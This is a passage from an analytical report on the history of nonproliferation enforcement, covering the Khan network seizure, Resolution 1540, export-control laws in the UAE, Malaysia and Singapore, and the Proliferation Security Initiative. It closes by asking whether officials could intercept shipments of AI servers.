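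The delay would look less risky if someone on the inside had been sabotaging the goods. Urs Tinner later said he had falsified some parts, and some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001. Swiss prosecutors put the start of his formal relationship with the agency in 2003. The Bikar papers count against early sabotage and perhaps support the later date. In March 2002, at Tinner's request, SCOPE sent drawings of poor-quality tubes to its supplier, which then sought a discount on about a fifth of its deliveries. The Institute for Science and International Security takes this as a sign that Tinner still wanted the parts to work.

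The last fifteen months of watching are the hardest to defend. By July 2002 British intelligence knew who the main customer was, where the parts came from and which city they passed through, and SCOPE had not yet shipped anything under Tahir's main order. Warning Malaysia then might have alerted Tahir, and the police there would have had no law to stop the goods under. The best alternative was probably to seize the first consignment leaving Dubai instead of the fourth. That would have required the same detailed knowledge of the shipping arrangements, and it is unclear whether the agencies had it in time. British customs did work with European partners to intercept other goods bound for Libya's weapons programmes, so it was possible to stop some shipments without breaking up the whole network.

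Waiting did less harm than it might have because Libya gave up its programme. If Gaddafi had kept what he already had, he would have lost only a small part of his order to the seizure and learned from it that there was a leak among his suppliers.

### After the seizure

Years of watching did not lead to simultaneous arrests. The CIA and MI6 approached the Malaysian police on 10 November, more than five weeks after the ship reached Taranto. Tinner had already left SCOPE with his hard disk. Tahir claimed that two weeks after the seizure he arranged another Turkish shipment of electrical equipment through Dubai, and that it reached Libya without trouble. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that early publicity about the seizure led members of the network to destroy evidence. Even without the publicity, the missing containers would have warned Tahir. To search premises before the network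 was warned, police in Malaysia, Dubai and Switzerland would have had to be ready on the day the ship was diverted, and preparing them would have meant telling more people in advance.

The Malaysian police briefed the prime minister within three days of receiving the request and published their findings on 20 February 2004. They concluded that neither SCOPE nor Malaysia had broken any law. They read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as controlling materials such as uranium and plutonium but not centrifuge parts. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about nuclear trade, and the police thought it would not have covered these parts anyway. Nothing in Malaysia's own Atomic Energy Licensing Act applied to the parts.

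The last point mattered most, because Malaysian prosecutors could charge people only under Malaysian law. The police supported it with weaker arguments. One was that the parts could not form a complete centrifuge, but the network worked by ordering incomplete sets of parts from different countries. The police's complaint about Europe was fair, though. Most of the middlemen they named were Europeans, from countries with much stronger export controls than Malaysia's, and European suppliers had provided the machine tools and some of the metal. In their report, the police asked the IAEA to investigate those people and rejected inquiries that "only certain countries" controlled.

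### The arrests, and why punishment was light

Malaysia detained Tahir on 28 May 2004 as a suspected threat to national security. By early 2005 it had announced no charges and had not let the IAEA question him. After his detention ended, the Taipei Times (2008) noted that officials had not said whether the investigation had found him innocent. SCOPE had closed by then.

The other main cases had reached this stage by early 2005:

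| Person | Alleged role | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Head of the network | Confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004; received a conditional pardon and went under house arrest |
| Urs Tinner | Oversaw production at SCOPE | Arrested in Germany in October 2004 |
| Friedrich Tinner, his father | Arranged European supplies | Free in Switzerland, under investigation |
| Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer | Tried to obtain equipment in South Africa | Arrested in Switzerland in November 2004 |
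| Johan Meyer of Tradefin | Made equipment for the Libyan plant | Arrested in South Africa in September 2004; admitted knowing its purpose and gave evidence against others |
| Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman in South Africa | Arranged production there | Arrested in Germany in August 2004 and bailed, then arrested again in South Africa |
| Peter and Paul Griffin | Ran Gulf Technical Industries | Under investigation in Britain and the United Arab Emirates |

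Prosecutors had to show that a supplier knew what the goods were for. Meyer's admission solved that problem in South Africa, but a trader who had handled only repackaged boxes, or parts with other uses, could plausibly deny knowing. The evidence was also scattered across investigations in at least ten countries, and some prosecutors did not know what their counterparts abroad had found out about their own citizens. Tinner's CIA connection may have created another difficulty, since a trial could expose the agency's methods or let him argue that he had been working for an allied government.

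The Dutch courts had met a similar obstacle with Khan twenty years earlier. In 1983, a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for nuclear espionage. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors gave up because they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there.

In 2004 the most important witnesses were again in Pakistan. The authorities there detained many people but had prosecuted none by early 2005. Khan insisted he had acted alone, but many experts doubted this, partly because military officers had travelled with him to North Korea. A trial could have tested what his superiors knew. Pakistan did not let any foreign investigator question him in person, so the IAEA had to send its questions in writing.

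Washington could have pressed harder for access to Khan, but it also wanted Pakistan's help in hunting al-Qaeda, much as it had needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. It had also been slow to build a public case against his network. In spring 2003 it imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory for missile deals but said it lacked the evidence to impose them for nuclear deals, although British intelligence had judged in July 2002 that his network was central to Libya's weapons programme. Sanctions may have required stronger evidence than an intelligence assessment, or the Americans may have wanted to avoid alerting the network. Khan's associates kept shipping parts through Dubai in the summer of 2003.

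## Getting transit countries to pass export control laws and use them

In 2004 the Malaysian police found that a local factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya without breaking any law. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had a similar gap. In 1992 an official at the American embassy there told a Washington law firm that, as far as the embassy knew, the country had no export controls. *Dubai*, by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American group that campaigns for stricter controls, reports that US officials later found some that were meant to stop people from smuggling out stolen cars, drugs and art.

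In 2003 the US government asked the United Arab Emirates to stop 66 American high-speed electrical switches, which can be used to detonate nuclear weapons. Customs officials let the switches go on to a Pakistani businessman with long-standing military ties, according to an article attached to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007). The officials may have had no legal grounds to hold the switches, or their superiors may not have wanted the switches held, which a new law would not change.

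### What Resolution 1540 requires

On 28 April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police published their findings, the UN Security Council tried to close the legal gap in all countries at once. According to Arms Control Today, American officials had spent nearly three months drafting a resolution, three more persuading the other four permanent members, and a final month persuading the rest of the Council.

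The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires every state to control exports, re-exports, transit and trans-shipment of goods that could help someone make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also act against illegal brokering, check end users, control the financing and transport of such trade, and set criminal or civil penalties. The goods include anything covered by the relevant international treaties and supplier arrangements. Many centrifuge parts are therefore covered, though the Malaysian police had thought no treaty controlled them.

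The resolution required "appropriate" and "effective" controls but let each government decide what those words meant. It set no minimum penalty and only encouraged states to draw up control lists, though customs officers can hardly enforce controls without them.

The Council set up a committee of its members to follow progress for two years, and has since renewed it. It asked each state to report within six months on what it had done or planned to do. The resolution gave the committee no inspectors and set no penalty for a state that did nothing, but it invited richer states to help others write and apply their laws. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that the process led some governments to consider their export controls for the first time.

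### Why some states objected

Several governments supported the aim but disputed the Council's right to pursue it this way. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but here the Council's fifteen members were telling all other states what laws to pass. According to a United Nations summary of the debate on 22 April, South Africa called such authority "unjust and unsustainable". Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments. Switzerland would accept lawmaking by the Council only in exceptional and urgent circumstances.

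Pakistan, whose scientist had run the network, was the most uneasy member of the Council. According to RFE/RL, its ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states held vetoes should not oversee nuclear controls. Cuba feared that the United States would treat the resolution as permission to intercept ships, and China had already had a reference to interdiction removed.

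Supporters replied mainly that the matter was urgent. Britain and Singapore said a treaty could take years to negotiate, and France pointed out that each state would still choose its own measures and penalties. Pakistan voted for the resolution after the sponsors revised it three times, but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the UN Security Council record.

The objectors had a good argument about legal authority, but the resolution limited their freedom less than they feared. The day before the vote, for example, India's ambassador wrote that India would "not accept externally prescribed norms or standards" on matters for its parliament (Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). In 2005 that parliament passed a law that criminalized unauthorized exports, transit and brokering of weapons-related goods,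 as the resolution required. *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions* attributes the law to American pressure.

Other governments moved much more slowly. Thailand began considering export controls in August 2004, after the resolution, but issued its rules only in October 2015 and delayed their start until January 2018. The Philippines enacted a law in November 2015 but still lacked the regulations to carry it out the following April. Washington could cite the duty the resolution imposed when it pressed such governments, but the resolution did not make any of them act quickly.

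### The Emirates pass a law

The United States had begun collecting its own evidence about the Emirates before the resolution. In 2002 the Commerce Department sent inspector Mary O'Brien there to conduct end-use checks. *U.S. Alarmed as Some Exports Veer Off Course* (Lipton 2008), a *New York Times* report, describes what she found. A supposed woodworking shop had ordered an advanced metal-shaping machine that could also make missile parts. The shop contained almost no sawdust, and the employees could not explain what they would do with the machine. A pistachio wholesaler had bought an infrared camera that apparently went to Iran, and he stalled a second inspection while he arranged to get the camera back.

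In nearly 40 per cent of O'Brien's checks over four years, the goods were missing or the buyer would not cooperate. She may have chosen firms that looked suspicious, so this figure can't be taken as the share of all trade that was diverted. But by 2007 the Emirates also figured in 58 criminal inquiries into American goods diverted to Iran, nearly half the total.

In 2005 American investigators found an American computer chip in an unexploded roadside bomb in Iraq and traced it from its maker, AMD, to Mayrow General Trading in Dubai and then to Iran. Washington pressed the Emirates to close Mayrow, but they resisted for two years, according to *Iranian Entities' Illicit Military Procurement Networks* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009). One weakness in the American position was that the Commerce Department had not required a licence for the chip, because it was not especially powerful. Washington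 was therefore asking Emirati officials to monitor goods that its own officials had not controlled.

On 26 February 2007 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs controls on dual-use goods, proposed a new category of countries called "destinations of diversion concern". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Group C* (2007) listed the considerations for putting a country in it:

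- how much trade passed through the country
- whether its export and re-export controls were inadequate
- whether it had shown that it could not control diversion
- whether its government was unwilling or unable to help stop shipments
- whether that government had kept out of the diversion itself

American exporters might then need more licences to sell to that country, and could expect longer delays, more conditions and more refusals. The notice named no country, but people in the trade widely assumed it was about the Emirates. The threat was serious for the Emirates, which received nearly $12 billion worth of American goods in 2007 and had invested heavily in becoming a trading hub. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control asked the bureau to list the Emirates among the first, and to consider how much a country traded with states such as Iran. In 2004 the group had counted 264 Iranian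 firms in the free zone beside Dubai's main port.

The Emirati government responded within weeks. In March its cabinet approved a draft export control law, its economy minister held talks in Washington, and the government closed Mayrow. By late March, Christopher Padilla, the Commerce official behind the proposal, had told colleagues that the Emirates would not be in the new group, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Burns (2007). The Emirates adopted the law in August.

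The threat probably produced the law, since years of polite requests had not. But Washington dropped the threat while the law was still a draft. It could have waited until the Emirates had written the regulations and begun issuing licences. It was lenient partly because it needed the Emirates for other things. Dubai hosted more US Navy ships than any other foreign port, American forces used an Emirati air base, and in 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the country worth more than $19.4 billion.

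### Nuclear power as an inducement

The Emirates also wanted nuclear power stations, and American law required a formal agreement with Washington before they could buy significant nuclear technology from the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010) reports that the two governments signed a first version in January 2009 and a revised one in May, which took effect that December.

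The agreement included two conditions that no earlier American agreement of this kind had. The Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on their territory. They also had to bring the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections into force before the United States would license any nuclear exports to them. The protocol entered into force on 20 December 2010.

The agreement treated export controls more weakly, listing them only as a subject on which the two countries intended to cooperate. Some members of Congress introduced legislation that would have required the president to certify that the Emirates had strengthened their controls and curbed illicit trade with Iran. Congress let the agreement go ahead without that requirement. Stein (2009), in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, had thought Congress unlikely to block the agreement despite the Emirates' lax controls.

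In July 2010, almost three years after adopting the export control law, the Emirates had still not issued regulations to implement it or fully staffed a national body to oversee it. They did meet the separate condition for their nuclear imports, which did not depend on this law.

The prospect of nuclear cooperation may still have encouraged some action. In September 2008, during the negotiations, the Emirati ambassador wrote to the US commerce secretary about six operations since June against ships bound for Iran. In April 2009, the month before the revised agreement, a new national committee on export controls first met. The ambassador had an interest in presenting his country well, but American officials also praised its cooperation. Australian officials reported that the Emirates had seized arms from a ship on its way to Iran that summer.

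### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia took six years after the Khan scandal to pass its Strategic Trade Act, and brought the act and its regulations fully into force in July 2011. Pressure to pass it came from both abroad and within Malaysia, according to *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*. The act covers transit, trans-shipment and brokering as well as exports, so it applies to middlemen as well as manufacturers. By 2016, Malaysia was reviewing the whole system. The act gave the government a legal basis for its 2025 permit rule on AI chips.

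The delay gave Iran an opening. In September 2008 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment describing 18 orders or attempted orders of American electronics and other goods for Iran through Mayrow and related firms in the Emirates, beginning in 2004. It described 13 more through a network in Malaysia, beginning in late 2006. Albright and colleagues, who studied the indictment before any court had tested it, conclude that the Malaysian network gradually replaced the one in Dubai. Mayrow took no part in the Malaysian orders after February 2007, while a Malaysian company called Vast Solution handled more of them. The Malaysian orders began before the Emirates closed Mayrow, so the closure probably sped up a move that was already under way.

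One of the alleged orders shows how easily the buyers could use a reputable institution's name to conceal their identity. In 2007 a manager at Toos Electronics, an Iranian company, wanted tilt-measuring instruments from a supplier in New Jersey. He told Vast Solution to name a Malaysian university's engineering department as the end user, and added that "you can use any other company as end-user" if that seemed better. The supplier shipped nine instruments to Malaysia in April, and Toos sent instructions for forwarding them to Iran.

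A Malaysian export control law might have given customs officers a reason to question such shipments. The law would have needed a catch-all control as well as a control list, since much of what the networks bought was ordinary electronics.

Singapore had resisted American requests in the 1980s, but its Strategic Goods (Control) Act came into force in 2003, before the Khan scandal broke and before Resolution 1540. By 2004 the government had its own motive for controlling exports. Its ambassador, Kishore Mahbubani, told the Security Council that one attack with weapons of mass destruction could physically destroy a small state, and that terrorist networks were deeply embedded in South-East Asia.

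Yet the American indictment also included a Singapore company, Cyberinn. In 2007 it allegedly received 211 radio control devices and accessories from Chicago as the named end user, then sent them to Iran by Iran Air on Vast Solution's instructions. Singapore's law had been in force for about four years, and the case shows that buyers could still find a willing firm there. It doesn't prove that the law was useless, because the devices may not have been on Singapore's control list and the exporter had lied about their destination.

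Singapore and Malaysia extradited Singaporean men to the United States over a plot to send radio modules to Iran. Some of the modules were found in bombs in Iraq. Extradition is real cooperation, and it can be politically difficult at home. But it shows little about whether a country uses its own export control law, because American prosecutors bring the case under American law.

### Telling a law in use from a law on paper

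Trade volumes, the wording of laws and promises of cooperation were all part of the American test in 2007, but a country can improve on the last two without stopping much. A controlling state could judge a transit state's effort more reliably in six steps:

1. Read the law to see whether it covers transit, re-exports, brokers and unlisted goods meant for a forbidden use.
2. Find out whether the government has issued regulations and a control list, and whether anyone has the job of applying them.
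3. Ask how many licences officials have granted and refused, how many shipments they have inspected and how many people the courts have convicted.
4. Make end-use checks before and after the law takes effect, choosing the firms in the same way each time.
5. Give the government a tip that identifies the company and the shipment, and see how quickly it acts and against whom.
6. Find out whether the forbidden buyers have stopped ordering or only moved to another country.

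The Emirates did poorly on the second step and had little to show on the third. In spring 2008, American officials said the country still needed to introduce an export licensing system, so there were no licensing figures to judge it by. By then the government had shut down more than twelve companies that it suspected of illegal exports or money laundering. It had also arrested a Jordanian businessman accused of trying to import a metal used in nuclear reactors and resell it to another country.

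The fourth step might have shown how much had changed, but the Commerce Department refused to give Lipton's newspaper or congressional investigators newer results from its checks. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassing an ally, whether or not the results had improved. Without them, outsiders had to rely on what people in the trade said. Nasser Hashempour of the Iranian Business Council in Dubai said the law had "virtually had no effect". Executives at several firms that Washington suspected reported no extra scrutiny, and one had not known that his firm was on an American warning list. They might have wanted to reassure their customers, but Michael Turner, who had run the department's enforcement office until 2007, also saw no real change. The law was less than a year old at the time, which partly excuses the apparent lack of change.

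The Emirates did better at acting on tips, but Emirati officials made the fair complaint that American warnings were often inaccurate or too vague to act on, and that Washington exaggerated the danger of ordinary goods. Clif Burns, an American export control lawyer, agreed about the exaggeration. A controlling state should therefore count a failure to act against the transit state only if its warning had given officials enough detail to find the goods.

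Whether the government charges anyone also matters. The two managers behind Mayrow allegedly placed most of their orders through four companies at the same address, so closing one firm would not have stopped them. In September 2008 the United States added 108 names connected with the Dubai and Malaysian networks to its Entity List of foreign parties that can receive controlled American goods only under licence. The listing warned American suppliers about those names, but not about any new front company.

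By 2010 the Emirates would stop particular shipments and close particular firms, often with American help, but they had no national system that could routinely catch the rest. Vann Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, told Congress that July that such actions "matter in the real world", and that customs and police were already enforcing the law while the government staffed the office meant to oversee it. He was right that seizing a cargo does more than passing a law and not using it. But a government that acts mainly on foreign tips will miss whatever foreign intelligence misses, and buyers can quickly shift their orders to places where no one is checking, as they did when they moved from Dubai to Malaysia.

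## Stopping a shipment on its way: the Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a freighter that the United States wanted intercepted, but neither country had a legal right to keep the cargo. American intelligence had followed the ship, the *So San*, from a North Korean harbour towards the Middle East. On 9 December, Spanish special forces boarded it from helicopters after the crew tried to avoid a boarding. They found 15 complete Scud missiles, 15 warheads and a chemical used in missile fuel, according to Joseph's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*.

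Two days later Yemen announced that it had bought the missiles for its own defence under a 1999 contract. No treaty prohibited the sale. Yemen's president assured Vice President Dick Cheney by telephone that he would buy no more missiles from North Korea, and the ship reached Yemen on 14 December. Sceptics suspected that the United States let the shipment through because it wanted Yemen's help in the coming war with Iraq. That may have made the decision easier, but American officials had no legal basis for seizing the missiles.

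Even the legal basis for boarding the *So San* was narrow. The ship had a North Korean owner and a Cambodian registration, but it was flying no flag, and a warship may board a ship that appears to have no nationality. Dunne (2013), a former British customs official, notes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that such a boarding is meant to find out where the ship is registered. He thinks it is difficult to justify searching the hold for that purpose.

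### An activity without an organisation

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in Kraków on 31 May 2003. That September the eleven founding countries agreed its Statement of Interdiction Principles. *Interdiction* means stopping, searching or seizing a shipment before it reaches its destination. The statement covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles and other systems that deliver them, and "related materials" going to or from countries and groups "of proliferation concern". A government that endorses it promises to share information quickly and to strengthen its own laws where they fall short. It also promises:

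- to search ships flying its own flag if it reasonably suspects them of carrying such cargo
- to consider seriously letting other countries board those ships
- to refuse suspect aircraft the use of its airspace, or make them land for inspection
- to control suspect goods that change ships or planes on its territory

These political promises have no legal force. Each government does only what it is "able and willing" to do, within its own laws and international law. The initiative has no treaty, secretariat or budget of its own. This suited the Bush administration, which disliked treaties and multilateral organisations, and it let the founders start work within days. Military, customs, intelligence and legal officials from 21 governments meet as the Operational Experts Group to plan exercises and compare past cases, but the group cannot order anyone to stop a ship.

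The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) names 115 countries and the Holy See. It includes Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Panama and Liberia, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered. China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia are absent, although Russia joined the initiative's leading group in 2004 and still belonged to it in 2013.

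The initiative remains active. Experts from 26 countries attended an exercise in Tokyo in December 2025, according to the *APER Joint Statement* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In October 2026 the participants promised to share intelligence more closely on shipments to and from Iran, The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran* reports. They timed the promise to the first anniversary of the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

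Even if the initiative had existed in 2002, Spain would still have had to release the *So San*, because the statement gives nobody new legal powers. UN sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2009 changed the law more. If a similar ship sailed today, Spain could ask Cambodia for permission to board it and seize the missiles, provided Cambodia had written the sanctions into its own law.

### Who may stop a cargo, and where

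A port is usually the easiest place to stop a cargo, because customs officers there can detain, search and seize goods under national law. How much they can do depends on why the goods are in the port. A local exporter normally needs a licence, which officers can ask to see. If a container is waiting on the quay for another ship, officers have time to check its papers and open it. If it stays aboard a ship that is only calling at the port, they have to find it on the cargo list in advance and unload it without delaying the voyage. Many countries allow this only when officers have good reason to think the goods break UN sanctions.

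A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial waters, which reach up to 12 nautical miles from its shore. Foreign ships still have a right of *innocent passage*, which lets them sail through as long as they do not threaten the state's peace, good order or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists twelve kinds of activity that break this condition, and carrying weapons of mass destruction is not one of them. Most governments conclude that such a cargo does not entitle them to board a passing ship, though some think a coastal state could pass a law allowing such boardings.

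On the high seas, a ship is subject only to the authority of its flag state, the country where it is registered. A foreign warship can board without that country's permission if it has reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or illegal broadcasting, or that the ship has no nationality. Suspicion of weapons smuggling is not enough. Joseph pointed out in 2004 that the initiative gave nobody the right to stop a Pakistani ship taking a nuclear warhead to North Korea. Government ships on non-commercial service are immune from foreign boarding altogether.

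A 2005 protocol to a maritime safety convention made it a crime to transport such weapons, or equipment that the shipper intends for them. It also set out a procedure for boarding ships, but still required the flag state's consent. The protocol came into force in 2010 and binds only the countries that have joined it. By 2013 some of the initiative's 21 leading governments had not signed it, and some that had signed had not ratified it.

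A government has authority over the airspace above its land and territorial waters. It can refuse to let a suspect aircraft cross, or let it cross on condition that it lands for inspection. Turkey did the latter when it let an Iranian aircraft bound for Syria cross only if it made a "technical stop" at Diyarbakir, where officials found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells. In an extreme case, a government can send fighters to force an aircraft down, though it must not endanger the people on board. Scheduled airline flights have treaty rights to cross many countries without asking first, but a country can still require them to land. In international airspace, the initiative has no legal basis for stopping an aircraft.

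### Asking a flag state for permission

Suppose American officials learn that a ship already at sea is carrying centrifuge parts. They ask the flag state who operates the ship and whether they may board it. Meanwhile, they ask the operator to divert it and ask a friendly country to let it into port. They also move a naval vessel within reach in case the operator refuses. If the ship comes in, customs officers unload the suspect container and usually let the ship and crew leave, unless they suspect the shipping company was involved. The goods normally go back to the exporting country, which has the best chance of prosecuting someone.

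The United States has tried to settle the first of these steps in advance. It signed its first ship-boarding agreement with Liberia in February 2004, and agreements with Panama and the Marshall Islands followed that year. By 2018 these were the three largest ship registries by tonnage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). It lists eight more agreements:

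| Year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Belize, Croatia, Cyprus |
| 2007 | Malta, Mongolia |
| 2008 | Bahamas |
| 2010 | Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |

The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a boarding. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* found in 2007 that four of the agreements then in force let the United States board if the flag state had not replied within two or four hours. It estimated that the agreements and the initiative's core supporters together covered perhaps 70 per cent of the world's commercial fleet by tonnage. But a smuggler can avoid an agreement by using a ship registered somewhere else, and registrations are easy to change.

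Permission to board does not always include permission to seize the cargo. A boarding party at sea may be unable to reach a container in the middle of a stack, let alone search it, and the cargo list is unlikely to show what is really inside. Officials therefore nearly always prefer a voluntary diversion. This worked with the *BBC China* in 2003, although the ship's flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, had no boarding agreement until 2010.

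Most interdictions therefore happen in ports, and officials can stop some exports even earlier by refusing a licence. Participating states were slow to plan for this. In the initiative's early years, defence ministries often led the delegations, and the exercises mostly involved intercepting ships at sea. As late as 2012, the US Navy led three of the four live exercises. A tabletop exercise in Dubai that year had no military part and dealt with a single container in port. Dunne thinks most exercises should look like that one.

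Customs officers may still hesitate to act on a tip. In several participating countries, their agency has to pay the costs if it holds a shipment that turns out to be legal. Some officers will act only on evidence of an offence, which is a higher standard than the "reasonable suspicion" in the statement.

### What the initiative has stopped

American officials made large claims for the initiative in its early years but gave few details that anyone could check. In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited it with 11 interdictions. A senior State Department official said the partners had worked together about two dozen times between April 2005 and April 2006, and soon afterwards spoke of more than 30 shipments.

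In 2008 the US government described five cases to foreign officials at a conference in Washington, and Boese, in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, summarized them:

| Date | Cargo | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers that Iran could have used in its heavy-water reactor programme | After an American tip, a European government refused an export licence |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missile parts | A third country stopped them and returned them to the supplier's country |
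| February 2007 | American equipment for Syria that could test missile parts | Port authorities seized it and sent it back to the United States |
| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, which can go into rocket propellant | The shipment went to an Asian port instead, and the government there returned it |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile-related goods on a Syrian aircraft's planned round trip to North Korea | A country refused to let the aircraft cross its airspace, and the flight did not take place |

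None of the five cases involved armed sailors boarding a ship. Boese observes that four conflicted with national export controls or Security Council resolutions, so the governments might have stopped them without the initiative. Washington presumably chose cases it could defend in public, so they may not be typical.

The *BBC China* seizure is the initiative's most disputed success. Two former Bush administration officials implied in 2008 that the initiative deserved credit for it. John Wolf, assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, disagreed, as did foreign officials who knew the operation. They said it had grown out of earlier work, which fits the years British intelligence had spent tracking Khan. Germany and Italy were founding members, and the initiative may have made them quicker to help, but they might well have helped anyway.

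In 2011, American officials suspected the *M/V Light*, a Belize-registered ship with a North Korean crew, of carrying missile technology to Myanmar. Belize consented to a boarding under its agreement with the United States, but the crew refused to let the Americans aboard. The US Navy did not use force and instead followed the ship, which eventually turned back towards North Korea. If the suspicion was right, the Americans kept the cargo from its buyer. But nobody inspected it, and North Korea could have sent it again by another route.

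Governments keep most interdictions secret to protect their sources and their relations with one another. American officials said in 2008 that they did not know about every operation, because participants hid some from each other. The officials also disagreed about what counted as a success. One defined it as any occasion when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination", which would include many stops that customs officers made long before 2003.

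Even a complete list of interdictions would not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many shipments got through unnoticed. A rising number of interdictions could mean better cooperation, better intelligence or more smuggling. In 2007 the Arms Control Association compared the claim of 30 interdictions in three years with a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and suggested that the initiative's record was rather poor. The comparison is loose, because the initiative also covers missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

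### Objections from China, Indonesia and Malaysia

China doubted that the interdictions were legal and argued that dialogue would prevent proliferation better than force. It also had reason to distrust American tips, because faulty American intelligence had led to the detention of a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, in 1993 on suspicion of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, China and Russia insisted on removing the authority to use military force. China voted for the sanctions but immediately said it would not help stop ships or aircraft on or over the high seas.

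Indonesia and Malaysia also stayed out at first, despite American pressure. Both lie on the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, so any change in the right to stop passing ships would affect them greatly. Some governments feared the United States wanted to weaken innocent passage and the freedom of the high seas. Others thought their own citizens would see endorsing the initiative as subservience to Washington.

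John Bolton, the State Department official who championed the initiative, had encouraged the legal objection in 2003 by suggesting that the right of self-defence could justify some interdictions in international waters and airspace. The other members did not support him, and a year later he had not repeated the argument. The statement limits participants to actions consistent with international law, and in 2005 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, publicly praised the initiative. None of the disclosed cases appears to have broken the law of the sea, though outsiders cannot check the secret ones. But because the initiative stays within existing law, it has the same gaps as that law. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, conceded in 2006 that the initiative "has holes in it".

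The United States also weakened its own legal case by asking other countries to trust its reading of the law of the sea without joining the convention that sets out that law. In 2008 a senior US admiral told the Senate that the country's absence from the convention made it harder to expand the initiative.

The complaint about selectivity is harder to answer. Washington aimed the initiative at Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not at India, Pakistan or Israel, which had developed nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Asked about those three in November 2003, Bolton said that some states outside the treaties possessed such weapons "legitimately", and that he was worried about rogue states and terrorists. Joseph argues that a voluntary group can lawfully focus on the threats it considers greatest. That answers the legal objection, but threats can also come from allied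 countries, as Khan's sales from Pakistan had shown.

The statement's vagueness has probably helped it spread. It doesn't name the countries "of proliferation concern" or fully define "related materials", so each government could endorse its own interpretation. Malaysia endorsed the statement on 29 April 2014, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation group. By then it had an export control law. Indonesia still hadn't endorsed the statement a decade later. Governments outside the initiative can also help in particular cases, and the United States has approached even China about North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

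### Could officials stop a pallet of AI servers?

Stopping a shipment requires specific intelligence and a government that has authority where the shipment is and agrees to use it. It is also much easier if most countries consider the cargo illicit. Suppose a trader in South-East Asia sends a pallet of AI servers, the computers that hold AI chips, by air to a buyer in China whom American export rules bar from having them.

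The intelligence would have to be at least as precise as it was for the *BBC China*, and arrive much faster. In 2003 officials had time to find the ship's owner and arrange a port while the ship was under way. A cargo plane can cross Asia in a few hours, so customs officers would need the flight and the consignment number before the pallet was loaded or changed planes. The pallet would not look unusual, because expensive, compact goods are normal air cargo. By one estimate, air freight carried less than 1 per cent of world trade by volume in 2008 but 13 per cent by value.

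Opening the boxes would also prove less than it did in Taranto. Centrifuge parts bound for Libya were strong evidence of a weapons programme, whereas a server looks the same whoever is going to use it. If the papers named a real company in Malaysia as the buyer, the tip would have to include evidence that the company planned to send the servers on to China. An intelligence agency might know this from an intercepted message that it was unwilling to show to a customs officer.

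A willing government can easily stop an air shipment only at certain points on its route. The country of departure can hold the pallet, as can any country where it changes planes. If the trader books a direct flight, only the departure country can easily act. Countries along the route could order the plane to land, but few would do that to a scheduled flight because of some computers, especially if it was also carrying passengers. Once the plane is over the high seas, the initiative gives no one the right to stop it, and an agreement like the one with Liberia would not help because nobody can board an aircraft in flight.

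Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have endorsed the initiative, but their commitment covers only weapons of mass destruction and "related materials." Servers might count as related materials if they were going to a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons. The initiative would not apply to servers going to a company that trains commercial AI models, so officers would need another domestic rule to stop them, such as Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement for AI chips.

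The largest obstacle to stopping AI chips this way is that other governments have weaker grounds for holding them. The disclosed interdictions involved goods for Iran and Syria, and after 2006 Security Council sanctions gave governments a reason to stop such shipments that did not depend on American law. No Security Council resolution restricts AI chips for China, and China could veto one. Many governments want these chips for their own companies and see selling them as ordinary business. A customs service that might have to pay for a wrongful delay would have little reason to hold a valuable shipment mainly because it breaks an American rule.

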